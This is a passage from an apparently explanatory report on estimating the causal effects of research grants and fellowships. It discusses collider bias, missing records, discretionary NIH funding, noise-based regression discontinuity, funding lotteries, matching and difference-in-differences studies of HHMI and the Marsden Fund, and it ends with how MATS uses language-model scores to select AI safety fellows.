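An evaluator can avoid this form of collider bias by fixing the two groups on the day of the decision and keeping everyone in them. A near miss who wins the next round or leaves research stays in the rejected group. The studies of Chilean and European grants broke this rule by dropping rejected applicants who later won, since winning later also depends on both ability and the first decision.

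The outcome must also be defined for every applicant. Citations per paper is undefined for someone who publishes nothing, so using it excludes applicants who left research. Counting each original applicant's highly cited papers keeps them in the comparison with a value of zero.

The near misses' advantage can look much smaller when hits are counted per applicant instead of per paper. Suppose there are 100 researchers on each side of an NIH cutoff, and 80 winners and 68 near misses stay active, a gap like the one Wang and colleagues found. Each active researcher publishes 20 papers. If 13.3 per cent of the winners' papers and 16.1 per cent of the near misses' papers are hits, as in the study's first five years, the winners produce about 213 hits and the near misses about 219. The near misses' advantage is then 21 per cent per paper but only 3 per cent per applicant, not counting anything published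 by those who left.

A funder's own files record only the rejected applicants who apply again, so tracing the others requires other sources. Even public records can have large gaps for rejected work. Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied papers rejected by a computer science conference that publishes all its reviews, and could verify later citations for only 69.8 per cent of them.

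Gaps of that size can outweigh a grant's effect. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how many applicants are still in research after five years. She traces 95 of 100 narrow winners, of whom 57 are still in research, and 70 of 100 near misses, of whom 35 are. Among the people she traced, the shares are 60 and 50 per cent, so the grant appears to have raised the share still in research by 10 percentage points.

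If all 30 missing near misses are still in research and the five missing winners are not, then 57 per cent of winners and 65 per cent of near misses are still in research, and the grant appears to have lowered the share by 8 points. If the missing winners are still in research and the missing near misses are not, the figures are 62 per cent of winners and 35 per cent of near misses, a benefit of 27 points. Tracing another 20 near misses would narrow the range between these two estimates from 35 points to 15. Adding more applicants with the same proportion of missing records would not narrow it.

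## When scores do not settle who is funded

Staff at many funders read the applications as well as the scores, and they sometimes fund an applicant who scored below the cutoff or reject one who scored above it. If they choose on grounds that the scores leave out, their choices can bias a study even if it follows up every applicant. Whether this out-of-order funding ruins a near-miss comparison depends mostly on which groups the evaluator compares.

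### Rescuing the best near misses

Suppose 100 applicants score one point above a cutoff and 100 score one point below it. Half of each group are strong researchers who would publish 10 papers without a grant, and half are weaker ones who would publish 6. A grant adds two papers to anyone's total. The funder supports everyone above the cutoff. Staff also read the applications below it and choose 20 people to fund, all of them strong.

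The 20 rescued applicants publish 12 papers each, and the 80 rejected applicants with the same score average 7.5. An evaluator who compared funded and unfunded people with equal scores would find a gap of 4.5 papers, more than twice the true effect, because most of the rejected applicants are weaker. Leaving the 20 exceptions out of the study still gives an estimate that is too high, 2.5 papers, because the remaining near misses are then weaker than the narrow winners.

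A fuzzy design gives the right answer because it compares everyone on one side of the cutoff with everyone on the other. The 100 applicants above the cutoff average 10 papers and the 100 below it, including those rescued, average 8.4, a gap of 1.6. The first stage, which is the difference in funding rates between the two groups, is 80 percentage points, so the estimated effect is 1.6 ÷ 0.8 = 2 papers. The staff's skill at picking talented applicants doesn't bias this estimate, because the two groups had the same mix of people before the staff chose anyone.

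The fuzzy design fails if staff discretion removes the jump in the chance of funding at the line. If staff consider everyone within 20 points of the line and the chance of funding falls gradually with the score, there is no jump in funding to divide the jump in outcomes by.

The comparison also fails if officials move the cutoff to suit particular people. Suppose an official notices an impressive applicant one place below the cutoff, finds more money and lowers the cutoff to include her. If this happens in many rounds, the last person funded will tend to be unusually strong for her score, and dividing by the first stage can't correct for that. An evaluator would find no exceptions in the files, because the funding decisions all match the final cutoff. Increasing the budget because the whole round was strong is less harmful, as long as the evaluator compares people within the same round.

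### Out-of-order fellowships at the NIH

In *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, Ginther and Heggeness (2020) examined how often scores do not settle who receives an F32, the fellowship for which Jacob and Lefgren estimated a gain of about one paper. They interviewed staff at four NIH institutes and analysed the records of 14,276 people who applied between 1996 and 2008. Programme officers read the applications and reviews, then defend their preferred candidates at a staff meeting. Institutes use more discretion for fellowships than for R01s, partly because a fellowship costs only about $60,000, so a mistake wastes little money.

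The researchers had no record of the paylines, so they reconstructed them by counting awards, as Jacob and Lefgren had done. They called applicants "skipped" if their scores met the payline but they received no award, and "reached" if their scores missed it but they received one.

Funding followed the scores exactly in only 37.5 per cent of the 701 rounds. These rounds were mostly small and contained 10.7 per cent of the applicants. Ginther and Heggeness counted a round as suitable for a fuzzy regression discontinuity design if fewer than 10 per cent of its cases were exceptions. That included 61.5 per cent of the rounds but less than half of the applicants. They conclude that evaluators should not use regression discontinuity where staff often override the rankings, and should use it only with caution for federal science awards in general.

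This is too strong as a judgement on fuzzy designs. The method needs a clear jump in the chance of funding, and Jacob and Lefgren measured a jump of 34 percentage points for this same fellowship. It does not require exceptions to stay below 10 per cent. In the example above, staff funded 20 per cent of the near misses without biasing the estimate.

Two parts of the warning still hold. Some institutes departed from the scores so freely that they had no real cutoff. Institutes also shifted money between rounds and programmes, partly in response to the number and quality of applicants. If they ever did so to fund a particular applicant just below the cutoff, the groups on either side would not be comparable.

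Ginther and Heggeness instead used a matched comparison, which directly compares funded people with unfunded ones and is therefore more vulnerable to discretion. They argue that the institutes could not see anything that was missing from their data either, but this is hard to reconcile with their own account of staff reading whole applications.

The results suggest that staff chose less well than reviewers. Reached applicants were 5.1 percentage points less likely than skipped applicants to win an NIH research grant later, even though only the reached applicants had received the fellowship.

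Exceptions for larger grants may be better chosen. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) linked worse NIH scores to fewer publications and citations, but among the roughly 1 per cent of funded R01s with a percentile worse than 50, worse scores went with more citations. This suggests that officials had found applications better than their scores implied. Officials probably need a strong case to make such a rare exception. An evaluator can't know beforehand how well officials chose, so an estimate that doesn't depend on their choices is safer.

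### The NIH after paylines

In November 2025, the NIH announced that its institutes would no longer rely on paylines. In February, NIH (2026) went further, stating that the new strategy "does not allow paylines". Officials said at an August webinar, transcribed by NIH (2026), that programme officers now review the applications in their field, discuss them with colleagues and make recommendations, and that the institute's director makes the final decision. The director of the drug abuse institute said that staff may discuss why even an application in the first percentile should not be funded.

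The change mainly affects the half of the institutes that had paylines, whose awards were best suited to near-miss comparisons. For their newer awards, the chance of funding may not jump at any score.

Some applicants who can win funding no longer receive a final score. To clear a backlog left by a lapse in government funding in 2025, NIH review panels have been discussing only 30 to 35 per cent of applications instead of about half. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), the middle third remain eligible for funding without being discussed, but only discussed applications get an overall score. An evaluator could use the boundary between the discussed applications and the middle third as the cutoff, with the assigned reviewers' preliminary scores as the running variable. This would work only if discussion made funding much more likely. The panel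 also votes on which applications go into the middle third, so members could move an application they favour across the boundary.

*NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous NIH reviewer, suggests that awards were already following the scores less closely. In earlier years, almost every application up to about the 9th percentile won funding, but that threshold had dropped to the 4th. At least part of the drop came from the NIH paying for several years of a grant at once, which meant it could afford fewer grants. Relying on memory of a single panel, DrugMonkey also reports that many excellent applications went unfunded while some with weaker scores won.

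The NIH's proposal to hide final scores from its own staff could help evaluators who used the line between the top two categories as a cutoff. Staff would know that an application was "competitive" but not that it had missed the top category by a single point, so they couldn't choose to fund it because it came so close.

Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, urges NIH to publish the scores of all applications, funded and unfunded, instead of hiding them. This would let outsiders run near-miss comparisons. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objects that hiding scores would make it harder for applicants, Congress and the public to see when funding decisions depart from the reviewers' judgments.

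### How much a few points mean

Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) note in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* that reviewers often disagree about the same proposal, particularly when it is near the funding line. Ginther and Heggeness cite an experiment by Pier and colleagues (2018) that imitated NIH review and found little agreement about the quality of proposals. An average can hide such disagreement. An official explained at the NIH webinar that a panel could arrive at a score of 30 after discussion whether three reviewers had each given the application a 3 or had given it a 1, a 3 and a 6.

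Scores are still informative. Li and Agha found that worse-scored R01s had fewer citations, which works out at a drop of roughly 1.6 per cent per percentile point. The drop was steepest among the very best scores.

A difference of two or three points in score, though, predicts almost nothing about an individual grant. The papers from each grant received 291 citations on average, with a standard deviation of 574. A score two points worse would lower the expected number by about nine.

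This may explain a result that the drug abuse institute's director reported at the NIH webinar. When stimulus money let the institute fund applications just past its cutoff, it later found no difference between them and its ordinary grants. The director took this as a sign that scores do not predict success. The result fits equally well with scores that separate good applications from poor ones but can't separate applications that scored about the same. Near-miss comparisons work best when this is true of the scores.

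### Treating noise as a lottery

Evaluators usually cite noise in the scores as a reason to trust a near-miss comparison, but then base the estimate on fitted lines. Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, base the estimate on the noise itself. They assume that each person's score equals an unobserved true level plus random error. If evaluators know how large the errors tend to be, they can weight winners and losers so that the two groups have the same mix of true levels.

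In a hypothetical case, reviewers score 100 strong and 100 weak applicants from 1 to 4, and the funder gives grants to those who score 3 or 4. As before, strong applicants publish 10 papers without a grant, weak ones publish 6, and a grant adds 2 to either number.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strong applicants | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Weak applicants | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
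| Average papers | 6.8 | 7.6 | 10.4 | 11.2 |

The evaluator can't tell who is strong. Comparing applicants who scored 3 with those who scored 2 gives an estimated effect of 2.8 papers, which is too high because more of those who scored 3 are strong. But the evaluator can correct for this if earlier tests, in which several panels scored the same applications, have shown how often strong and weak applicants get each score. Counting everyone who scored 3 three times and subtracting everyone who scored 4 once leaves 90 − 40 = 50 strong winners and 60 − 10 = 50 weak ones. Counting everyone who scored 2 three times and subtracting everyone who scored 1 once leaves 50 strong and 50 weak losers. The weighted averages are 10 papers for winners and 8 for losers, and the difference of 2 papers is the true effect.

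The general result, in a simplified notation, is

expected estimate = average of h₊(u) × τ(u) + average of [h₊(u) − h₋(u)] × Y₀(u)

where u is an applicant's true level, τ(u) is the effect of funding at that level and Y₀(u) is the average output there without funding. h₊(u) and h₋(u) are the average weights that applicants at level u receive as winners and as losers. The first term is a weighted average of the effects of funding. The second is selection bias, which disappears if the two weights are equal at every level. Finding such weights requires knowledge of the noise, but no assumption that output follows a straight line.

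Eckles and colleagues tried the method on 11,306 HIV patients in South Africa, who qualified for immediate treatment if a count of their immune cells was below 350. Another study had measured 553 people twice, which showed how much the count varied by chance. Near the cutoff, this variation made it almost random who qualified. The researchers estimated that qualifying for immediate treatment raised the share of patients still in care a year later by 11 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 to 21. Fitting lines to the data instead gave an estimate of 16 points, with an interval from 8 to 25. The noise-based estimate was less precise, but it did not depend on the shape of the lines.

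The method can also estimate the effect of moving the cutoff, which would help a funder decide whether to expand. Underestimating the noise in the scores makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, so an evaluator can be cautious and use a low figure for the noise.

Grant scores are harder to use than blood tests because a reviewer's disagreement may not be an error. If one reviewer gives a 1 where others give a 6, she may have recognised a promising idea that they missed. Her enthusiasm would then predict the applicant's later success, but the method assumes that noise in the scores does not predict success among applicants with the same true level. Reviewers can also adjust their scores to get the funding decision they want, which DrugMonkey regards as nearly universal. A funder could test for the first problem by having two panels score the same applications, then checking whether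 the gap between their scores predicts later output among funded applicants.

### Drawing lots among close proposals

Some funders remove the uncertainty about what counts as noise by drawing lots themselves. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) does this for proposals its reviewers can't separate. Under its *Guidelines for reviewers and referees* (2025), panel members discuss each proposal and then vote privately on a scale from 1 to 9. A statistical model ranks the proposals, accounting for differences in members' strictness and for missing votes. The foundation then sets the funding line where the money runs out. If the line falls within a group of proposals of similar quality, the foundation can choose among them at random or fund none of them.

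The foundation first tried drawing lots on a fellowship for postdoctoral researchers and extended the option to all its schemes in 2021. Draws are still uncommon. Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress* reports that 4.5 per cent of project applications are decided by lot.

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, uses chance much more widely. Since 2022 its fellows have only checked whether applications for its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000, are good enough. About 60 per cent pass, and a draw decides which of those are funded, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 round the British Academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications. If 60 per cent passed as usual, around 720 applications entered the draw and about a third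 of them won.

Comparing winners and losers in the Swiss draws gives a local effect, for proposals right at the funding line. The British draw covers most of the applicants, so the same comparison could show the grants' effect on strong applicants as well as borderline ones.

So far, only one small trial, in New Zealand, has used a lottery to measure the effect of funding. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues followed 88 researchers who had entered the national health research funder's lottery, for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the losers' rate (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 1.39), and their citation rate was 1.06 times as high (0.79 to 1.43). Because the results are consistent with anything from a loss of a third of someone's publications to a gain of more than a third, the trial could not detect an effect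 as small as the roughly 6 per cent estimated for the R01. A single British Academy round has about eight times as many people. The academy extended its trial to 2028 because the grants last up to two years and their research results were not yet available.

British Academy figures show that after the change, the share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13 to 19 per cent, and their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 per cent. The gap between the two shares stayed at two points, although the Academy describes the process as less open to unconscious bias. Their share of awards rose because more of them applied. Any remaining bias would have to arise at the quality check, because the draw is random.

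One objection to lotteries is that they discard reviewers' knowledge. The Swiss procedure largely avoids this problem because it uses chance only after voting has failed to separate the proposals. The objection is stronger against a draw among 60 per cent of applicants. The Society for Neuroscience similarly argues that NIH scores may not distinguish two closely ranked applications but can still reveal an important difference between the top and bottom of a group. Li and Agha's finding that scores predict best among the strongest applications also suggests that a wide draw loses useful information. For grants of £10,000, that loss may be smaller than the cost of ranking every application carefully.

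Lotteries may also attract more applications. Since the British Academy introduced its draw, applications have grown by about 70 per cent. That lowers each applicant's chances and uses up some of the time the academy hoped to save its assessors, who must still check every proposal.

Rejected applicants seem to accept the result more readily when chance decides it, according to the academy's chief executive in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). In an ordinary competition, part of the gap between narrow winners and near misses may come from discouragement. People who lose a draw may be less likely to give up. A study of a lottery would then show a smaller effect than a near-miss comparison, even if the money was equally useful.

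Ginther and Heggeness propose an experiment in which the NIH would randomly divide its review panels into three groups. Staff would choose freely among applications from the first group, follow rules and document every exception in the second, and draw lots among the best-scored applications in the third. Comparing the groups would show whether staff achieve the goals for which they override the scores, and the lottery would give an unbiased estimate of the effect of funding.

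## Matched comparisons without a cutoff

Some programmes have no scores that would support a near-miss comparison. For example, jurors for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private US funder of biomedical research, give nominees a letter grade but no continuous score (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009, *Incentives and Creativity*). Evaluators of such programmes can instead match funded people with unfunded people who have similar recorded traits.

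Matching can estimate the effect on most of the winners, not just those near a cutoff. But the evaluator has to assume that the recorded traits capture every difference between applicants that affects both who wins and how well they do later.

### From traits to weights

The evaluator first lists traits that might influence both selection and later success, such as age, field, degree and earlier papers. These must date from before the decision. The job someone held a year after applying may be a result of the grant, so matching on it could remove part of the effect.

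She then uses those traits to estimate each applicant's chance of funding, called the propensity score, p. This is usually done with logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The score is useful because two applicants seldom match on ten traits at once, but many have a similar p.

In an invented programme with 160 applicants, the only recorded trait is whether an applicant has a PhD. The papers are those that applicants published in the five years after applying.

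| | Chance of funding (p) | Funded | Average papers | Not funded | Average papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | 75% | 60 | 7 | 20 | 6 |
| No PhD | 25% | 20 | 3 | 60 | 2 |

Winners average 6 papers and losers 3, but most of that gap exists because more of the winners have PhDs. The evaluator could pair each winner with a loser who has the same p. The PhDs include 60 winners and only 20 losers, so she would have to use each of those losers three times.

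Weighting makes the same adjustment without forming pairs. Each winner counts once, and each loser counts p ÷ (1 − p) times, where p is the estimated chance that an applicant with the same characteristics wins. A loser with a PhD counts 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 times, and one without counts 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 1/3 times. The 80 losers now represent 60 people with PhDs and 20 without, the same mix as the winners. Their weighted average is (60 × 6 + 20 × 2) ÷ 80 = 5 papers, so the estimated effect is 1 paper, compared with 3 before weighting.

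That figure is the average effect on the winners, which a funder needs when judging the grants it has made. To estimate the average effect on all applicants, the evaluator would weight winners by 1 ÷ p and losers by 1 ÷ (1 − p).

Before looking at outcomes, she should check that the weighted groups are balanced, with similar ages, fields and past output. If they aren't, she should revise the model of who gets funded. Some winners may have no comparable rejected applicant. If every applicant with a PhD had won, p would be 1 for them and the formula would divide by zero. She would have to drop those winners, and the estimate would no longer cover them.

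### A trait nobody recorded

Suppose the programme's interviewers could also see how motivated each applicant was. Motivated applicants publish four more papers than others, whether or not they are funded. Among applicants with PhDs and among those without, three quarters of the winners are motivated, compared with a quarter of the losers.

Motivation alone would then lead winners to publish (0.75 − 0.25) × 4 = 2 more papers than losers with the same degree. Since the matched gap is only 1 paper, the grant must have reduced output by one paper, perhaps because the programme took time people would have spent writing. The evaluator's table is the same whether the grant adds one paper or removes one, and the balance check passes either way because it covers only degrees.

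The same multiplication works for any hidden yes-or-no trait whose effect on output is the same for everyone:

bias = (share of winners with the trait − share of matched losers with it) × effect of the trait on the outcome

An evaluator can calculate how strong a hidden trait would have to be to explain her result. Here, a 25-point difference in motivation between funded and rejected applicants would be enough to produce the whole one-paper gap, even if the grant had no effect.

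Earlier output can reveal some hidden traits. Suppose that in the five years before applying, the winners with PhDs had averaged 8 papers and the losers 6, while those without PhDs had averaged 4 and 2. In both rows the winners' output later fell by one paper and the losers' stayed the same. Comparing these changes gives the correct answer:

effect = (winners' average after − before) − (losers' average after − before) = −1 − 0 = −1 paper

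This is a difference-in-differences estimate. It removes the effect of any advantage that stays constant over time, whether or not it was recorded. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the grant (the parallel trends assumption). This assumption fails if selectors favour people whose output is already rising quickly. The method is also not much use for students and career changers who have no earlier output in the field.

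Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues (2018) warn in *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* that comparing people with their own past can also worsen the bias from mistakes in the records and from early success leading to later success.

### Howard Hughes investigators and prize winners

HHMI funds people instead of projects, usually for five years at first, and typically renews the funding at least once. Azoulay and colleagues wanted to know whether this freedom led to more important discoveries than ordinary NIH grants. They studied 73 investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995. They had no information on the runners-up, so they drew their comparison group from 393 winners of early-career prizes such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. These prizes are small, so the winners still needed NIH grants.

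When HHMI appointed them, the investigators had already published an average of 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1 per cent, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. To find out which traits mattered for selection, the researchers interviewed HHMI's administrators, who said that juries looked for a major paper written without the nominee's former mentor and treated NIH funding as a sign of management ability. Their model of who gets appointed therefore included highly cited papers on which the scientist was the senior author, as well as NIH funding, gender, degree, career age and type of laboratory.

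Four investigators had records so strong that no prize winner was comparable, and 45 prize winners had almost no chance of appointment. Dropping both groups left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. The researchers then estimated the effect of appointment in several ways.

| Method | All papers | Papers in the most-cited 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting only for basic traits such as age and gender | +52% | +162% |
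| Weighting the prize winners to resemble the investigators | +25% | +126% |
| Comparing changes over time, unweighted | +19% | +44% |
| Comparing changes over time, weighted | +39% | +97% |

The researchers prefer the last row, which combines both corrections. Investigators had been unusually productive just before their appointment, so an unweighted comparison of changes probably measures their gains from too high a starting point. The estimates in that row are still imprecise, with 95 per cent intervals of 13 to 73 per cent for all papers and 23 to 215 per cent for the most cited. All four methods show a gain, but its size depends heavily on the method.

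The timing gives some evidence that the appointments had a real effect. After weighting, the two groups' output followed the same path before the appointments and for about three years afterwards. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. If the juries had merely selected people during a productive period, the gap should have opened sooner.

But juries may also have recognised scientists who were about to try something new. Azoulay and colleagues concede this, though they doubt that HHMI's juries were better at it than the prize juries, which drew on similar people. HHMI's juries did have more evidence, because they saw nominees several years into independent careers, while the prize juries chose people who were just starting out.

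The investigators also published about a third more "flops", papers cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as evidence of risk-taking, which would be hard to explain if HHMI had simply picked the best scientists. The evidence is weakened by the fact that the investigators published more papers of every kind, with total output rising by roughly the same proportion as flops.

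Even if the estimate is free of selection bias, it combines the effect of freedom with that of HHMI's generous budgets. HHMI investigators published no more per dollar than NIH-funded researchers.

### Choosing among people who applied

Rejected applicants usually make a better comparison group than people who never applied. As Michie and colleagues pointed out, rejected applicants also wanted the award and were eligible for it. They filled in the same forms at the same time as the funded applicants, so the evaluator has the same records for everyone and a common date from which to count outcomes.

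In *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2021) studied a training programme that brought young physicians to the NIH for a short period of research. They followed 3,075 medical graduates who applied between 1965 and 1975, and compared those who attended with similar applicants who had passed an initial screen but were not selected. Attendees were twice as likely to take a research-focused job after their training, and they published more and won more grants over their careers.

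This case is closer to a research fellowship than HHMI is, because it tests whether brief training can draw people into a field. Limiting the comparison to applicants who passed the screen removes the weakest candidates. But the final selectors still preferred physicians who seemed most committed to research, and that commitment could produce the same difference in careers.

### What the reviewers' score adds

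Reviewers' scores may reflect talent or a good idea that the other records miss. In *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015) could use such scores for the Marsden Fund, New Zealand's main fund for basic research. Few funders release scores for unfunded proposals, according to Motu's *Evaluation of Marsden Fund shows Scientific Output Increased*.

The study covered 1,263 proposals that reached the fund's second round between 2003 and 2008, of which 41 per cent won money. It counted everything the team members published up to 2012, whether or not it came from the proposed project. In simplified form, the model was

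log(output after) = a + b × log(output before) + c × funded + d × panel rank + other controls

where c is approximately the proportional effect of funding. This is regression adjustment, not pairing or weighting, but it relies on the same assumption about hidden traits.

In the Marsden data, adjusting for the panel's rank increased the estimated benefit of a grant, whereas adjusting for a score normally shrinks it. In one set of models, funding raised citations by an estimated 11 per cent or so without controlling for rank, and by about 22 per cent after controlling for it. Among teams with similar past output, those the panels ranked higher went on to do slightly worse. Funded teams tended to rank higher, so leaving out rank lowers the estimate. Gush and colleagues suggest that the panels gave too much weight to past performance. The published version, Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2018),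 reports a range of 11 to 22 per cent for citations and 6 to 15 per cent for publications.

Matching on scores is difficult when a panel funds everyone above a cutoff and nobody below it, because no rejected applicant has the same score as a funded one, and the probability of funding, p, is always 1 or 0. The Marsden panels funded proposals this way, but the model could still separate the effect of rank from that of funding because cutoffs varied between panels and because it assumed that output changes linearly with rank. In effect, it extended a near-miss comparison to every proposal. Matching is easiest where officials often departed from the scores, but there the officials chose winners for reasons they didn't record.

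The fuller Marsden models also control for whether anyone on the team won a later grant from the fund, which breaks the rule of using only traits from before the decision. If a first grant helps a team win the next one, this control removes part of the first grant's benefit from the estimate and can also introduce collider bias.

The same data show how comparing changes in output can mislead. Without funding, a team that had published twice as much as another before the decision would have published only about 1.7 times as much afterwards, because very high and very low output both tended to drift back towards the average. Difference-in-differences, in proportional terms, assumes that the team would still have published twice as much. When Gush and colleagues used changes in publications, the estimated effect of funding hardly moved, but the apparent extra growth of early-career teams doubled.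 Evaluators of a programme that favours newcomers could mistake some of that growth for the programme's effect unless they compare those teams with other newcomers.

Among the Marsden teams, early-career researchers did not clearly benefit more from funding than others. Gush and colleagues describe an earlier study by Arora and Gambardella of 1,473 applications by economists to the US National Science Foundation. That study compared changes in output and found that funding helped younger economists but not senior ones.

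### People who attend effective altruism conferences

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and its donors fund much of the work on AI safety. Organisers of its conferences usually ask attendees how they benefited, which requires attendees to judge what would have happened if they had not gone. Fodor and Tidmarsh, who helped organise a 2023 conference in Australia, instead asked attendees about their behaviour and attitudes before the event and again six months later. They asked the same questions of people who had not attended, whom they recruited mainly through a mailing list and social media.

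The two groups were quite different from the start. Attendees had been to 5.7 of the movement's events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for the others, and had 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9. Attendees had donated less, A$839 compared with A$2,430, and were more likely to have applied for grants and jobs. Fodor and Tidmarsh suspect that the attendees were younger and included more students, but they could not match on age because they had not asked about it.

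Of 20 numerical measures, only donations changed differently in the two groups. Attendees' donations rose by A$43, while the comparison group's fell by A$1,263. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred, but the conference probably did not cause it. Some Australians give once a year, just before the tax year ends in June. The first survey's six-month window included June and the second survey's did not, so annual donors appeared to stop giving. The comparison group included several large donors, and excluding three of them reduced the gap to A$341. The parallel trends assumption failed because the two groups gave on different schedules.

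The other results suggest that the conference did not greatly change the average respondent. Fodor and Tidmarsh say they can rule out effects larger than about 20 per cent on most measures. But only 78 people completed the study, and about 42 per cent of those who answered the first survey did not answer the second. If a conference changes the careers of only one attendee in ten, a sample this size would include about four such people. Respondents also reported how recently they had applied for jobs in the movement, but not whether they had found one.

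A better comparison group would be people who were accepted but could not attend. They wanted to attend and passed the same selection, although whatever kept them away, such as a new job, might also affect what they did next. Fodor and Tidmarsh approached some of these people.

### How often matching gets the right answer

The best-known test of matching uses a US job-training experiment that assigned places at random. Researchers set aside the real control group, replaced it with similar people from national surveys, and checked whether matching could reproduce the experiment's result. Dehejia and Wahba (2002) found that it could. Smith and Todd (2005) reanalysed the same data and found that success depended heavily on which traits and participants the analysis included. The best of the methods they tried combined matching with a comparison of changes over time.

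Citing both papers, Azoulay and colleagues say that matching tends to reproduce experimental results when evaluators have detailed data on people's traits, draw both groups from similar labour markets and measure outcomes the same way for everyone. A study of rejected applicants can usually meet the last two conditions if it traces both groups equally well. It is harder to judge whether the data on traits are detailed enough, especially when an interview decided who got in.

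In science funding, the available tests compare adjusted estimates with cutoff estimates. Jacob and Lefgren's adjusted and cutoff estimates were close for both NIH awards, at roughly one extra paper each. Gush and colleagues interpret this similarity as a sign that selection bias among NIH applicants is small. For the Marsden Fund, they compared the six proposals on either side of each cutoff and estimated an effect of about 12 per cent, within the range of their other results.

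Neither test was likely to find a disagreement, because the cutoff estimates were imprecise. The Marsden cutoff estimate's 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of about 25 per cent to a gain of about 70 per cent, and the R01 estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a loss. The adjusted estimates could be twice the true effect and still agree with the cutoff estimates. Both tests also used rejected applicants with scores on file, so they provide little evidence about comparisons with people who never applied.

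Even a clear difference between the matched and cutoff estimates would not prove that matching had failed, because a cutoff estimate covers only applicants near the funding cutoff. If the strongest winners gain the most from funding, the matched estimate should be larger, and there are weak signs of this pattern in the European Research Council data.

A funder that awards grants by lottery could test matching more rigorously. The British Academy, for example, could estimate the effect of its grants by comparing winners and losers of its draw. It could then match the same winners with applicants who had failed its quality check and see whether the estimate changed.

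## The scores AI safety programmes keep

MATS is an AI safety fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. It has scores for more than 2,000 applicants to a single round, including those it rejected. But it uses its numerical cutoff only to choose which applicants reach the mentors, who then select fellows by their own standards.

A set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026 made summaries of these scores public. The overview, MATS (2026), is unsigned, but it uses MATS's internal data and recommends how to choose the next cohort, so MATS staff or someone working for them probably wrote it. The technical notes also mention a CLAUDE.md file, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI model probably did part of the work. The text contradicts the tables in several places, and the tables are more reliable.

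### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

The analyses focus on the summer 2026 cohort, the largest so far according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. In most earlier rounds, each mentor reviewed their own applicants, but for this one MATS first reviewed everyone centrally.

Applicants to MATS first described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research or policy. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, removed those who clearly fell short. A language model then scored the rest against written criteria, and roughly the 600 with the best scores went on to the final stage. In that stage, applicants chose mentors, and each mentor, or group of mentors recruiting together, ranked their applicants. Those near the top of a list got offers, and the others went on a waiting list. The figure of 600 comes from MATS's *How many applicants made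 it to each stage?*.

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, an interview or other attention from a mentor | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |
| Went on the waiting list | 63 | 2.9% |

The number of applicants who reached the mentors depends on the definition. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* counts 1,059 people with an application to at least one mentor on file, rather than 804. An evaluator would have to determine which of them had passed the central review before looking for a jump at the cutoff.

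### How the language model scores applicants

For the empirical track, which 1,683 people chose, MATS combined the model's scores into one number called the composite. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula:

composite = 0.50 × m × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S

T = 0.50 × E + 0.30 × W + 0.20 × M

R is research skills, S is soft skills and T is technical execution. T combines machine-learning engineering (E), software engineering (W) and mathematics (M). The multiplier m is 1 if the applicant's research experience is directly relevant to the mentors she applied to, 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it is distant. The composite runs from 0 to 4.

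The model bases these scores partly on the applicant's résumé. According to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the model labels each skill or topic "familiar" if the applicant has only encountered it, "applied" if she has used it in a project or job, and "expert" if she has substantial experience with it, such as publications.

Suppose an applicant scores 3 for research skills, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 4 for software engineering, 3 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her T is 2.8. If the model classifies her research as being in a neighbouring area, her composite is 1.28 + 0.98 + 0.45, or about 2.7. If it classifies her research as distant, her composite is about 2.3. That difference of 0.4 is large compared with the gap between applicants who reached the mentors and those who did not. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports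 average composites of 2.46 and 1.78 for the two groups.

MATS chose the weights in its composite score by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* uses a statistical model to find the weights that best predict which applicants make a mentor's list. Mathematics rises from 7 to 23 per cent of the total and machine-learning engineering falls from 17.5 per cent to zero, but the new weights predict mentors' choices only slightly better. The weights don't have to be right for a near-miss comparison, as long as MATS used the score.

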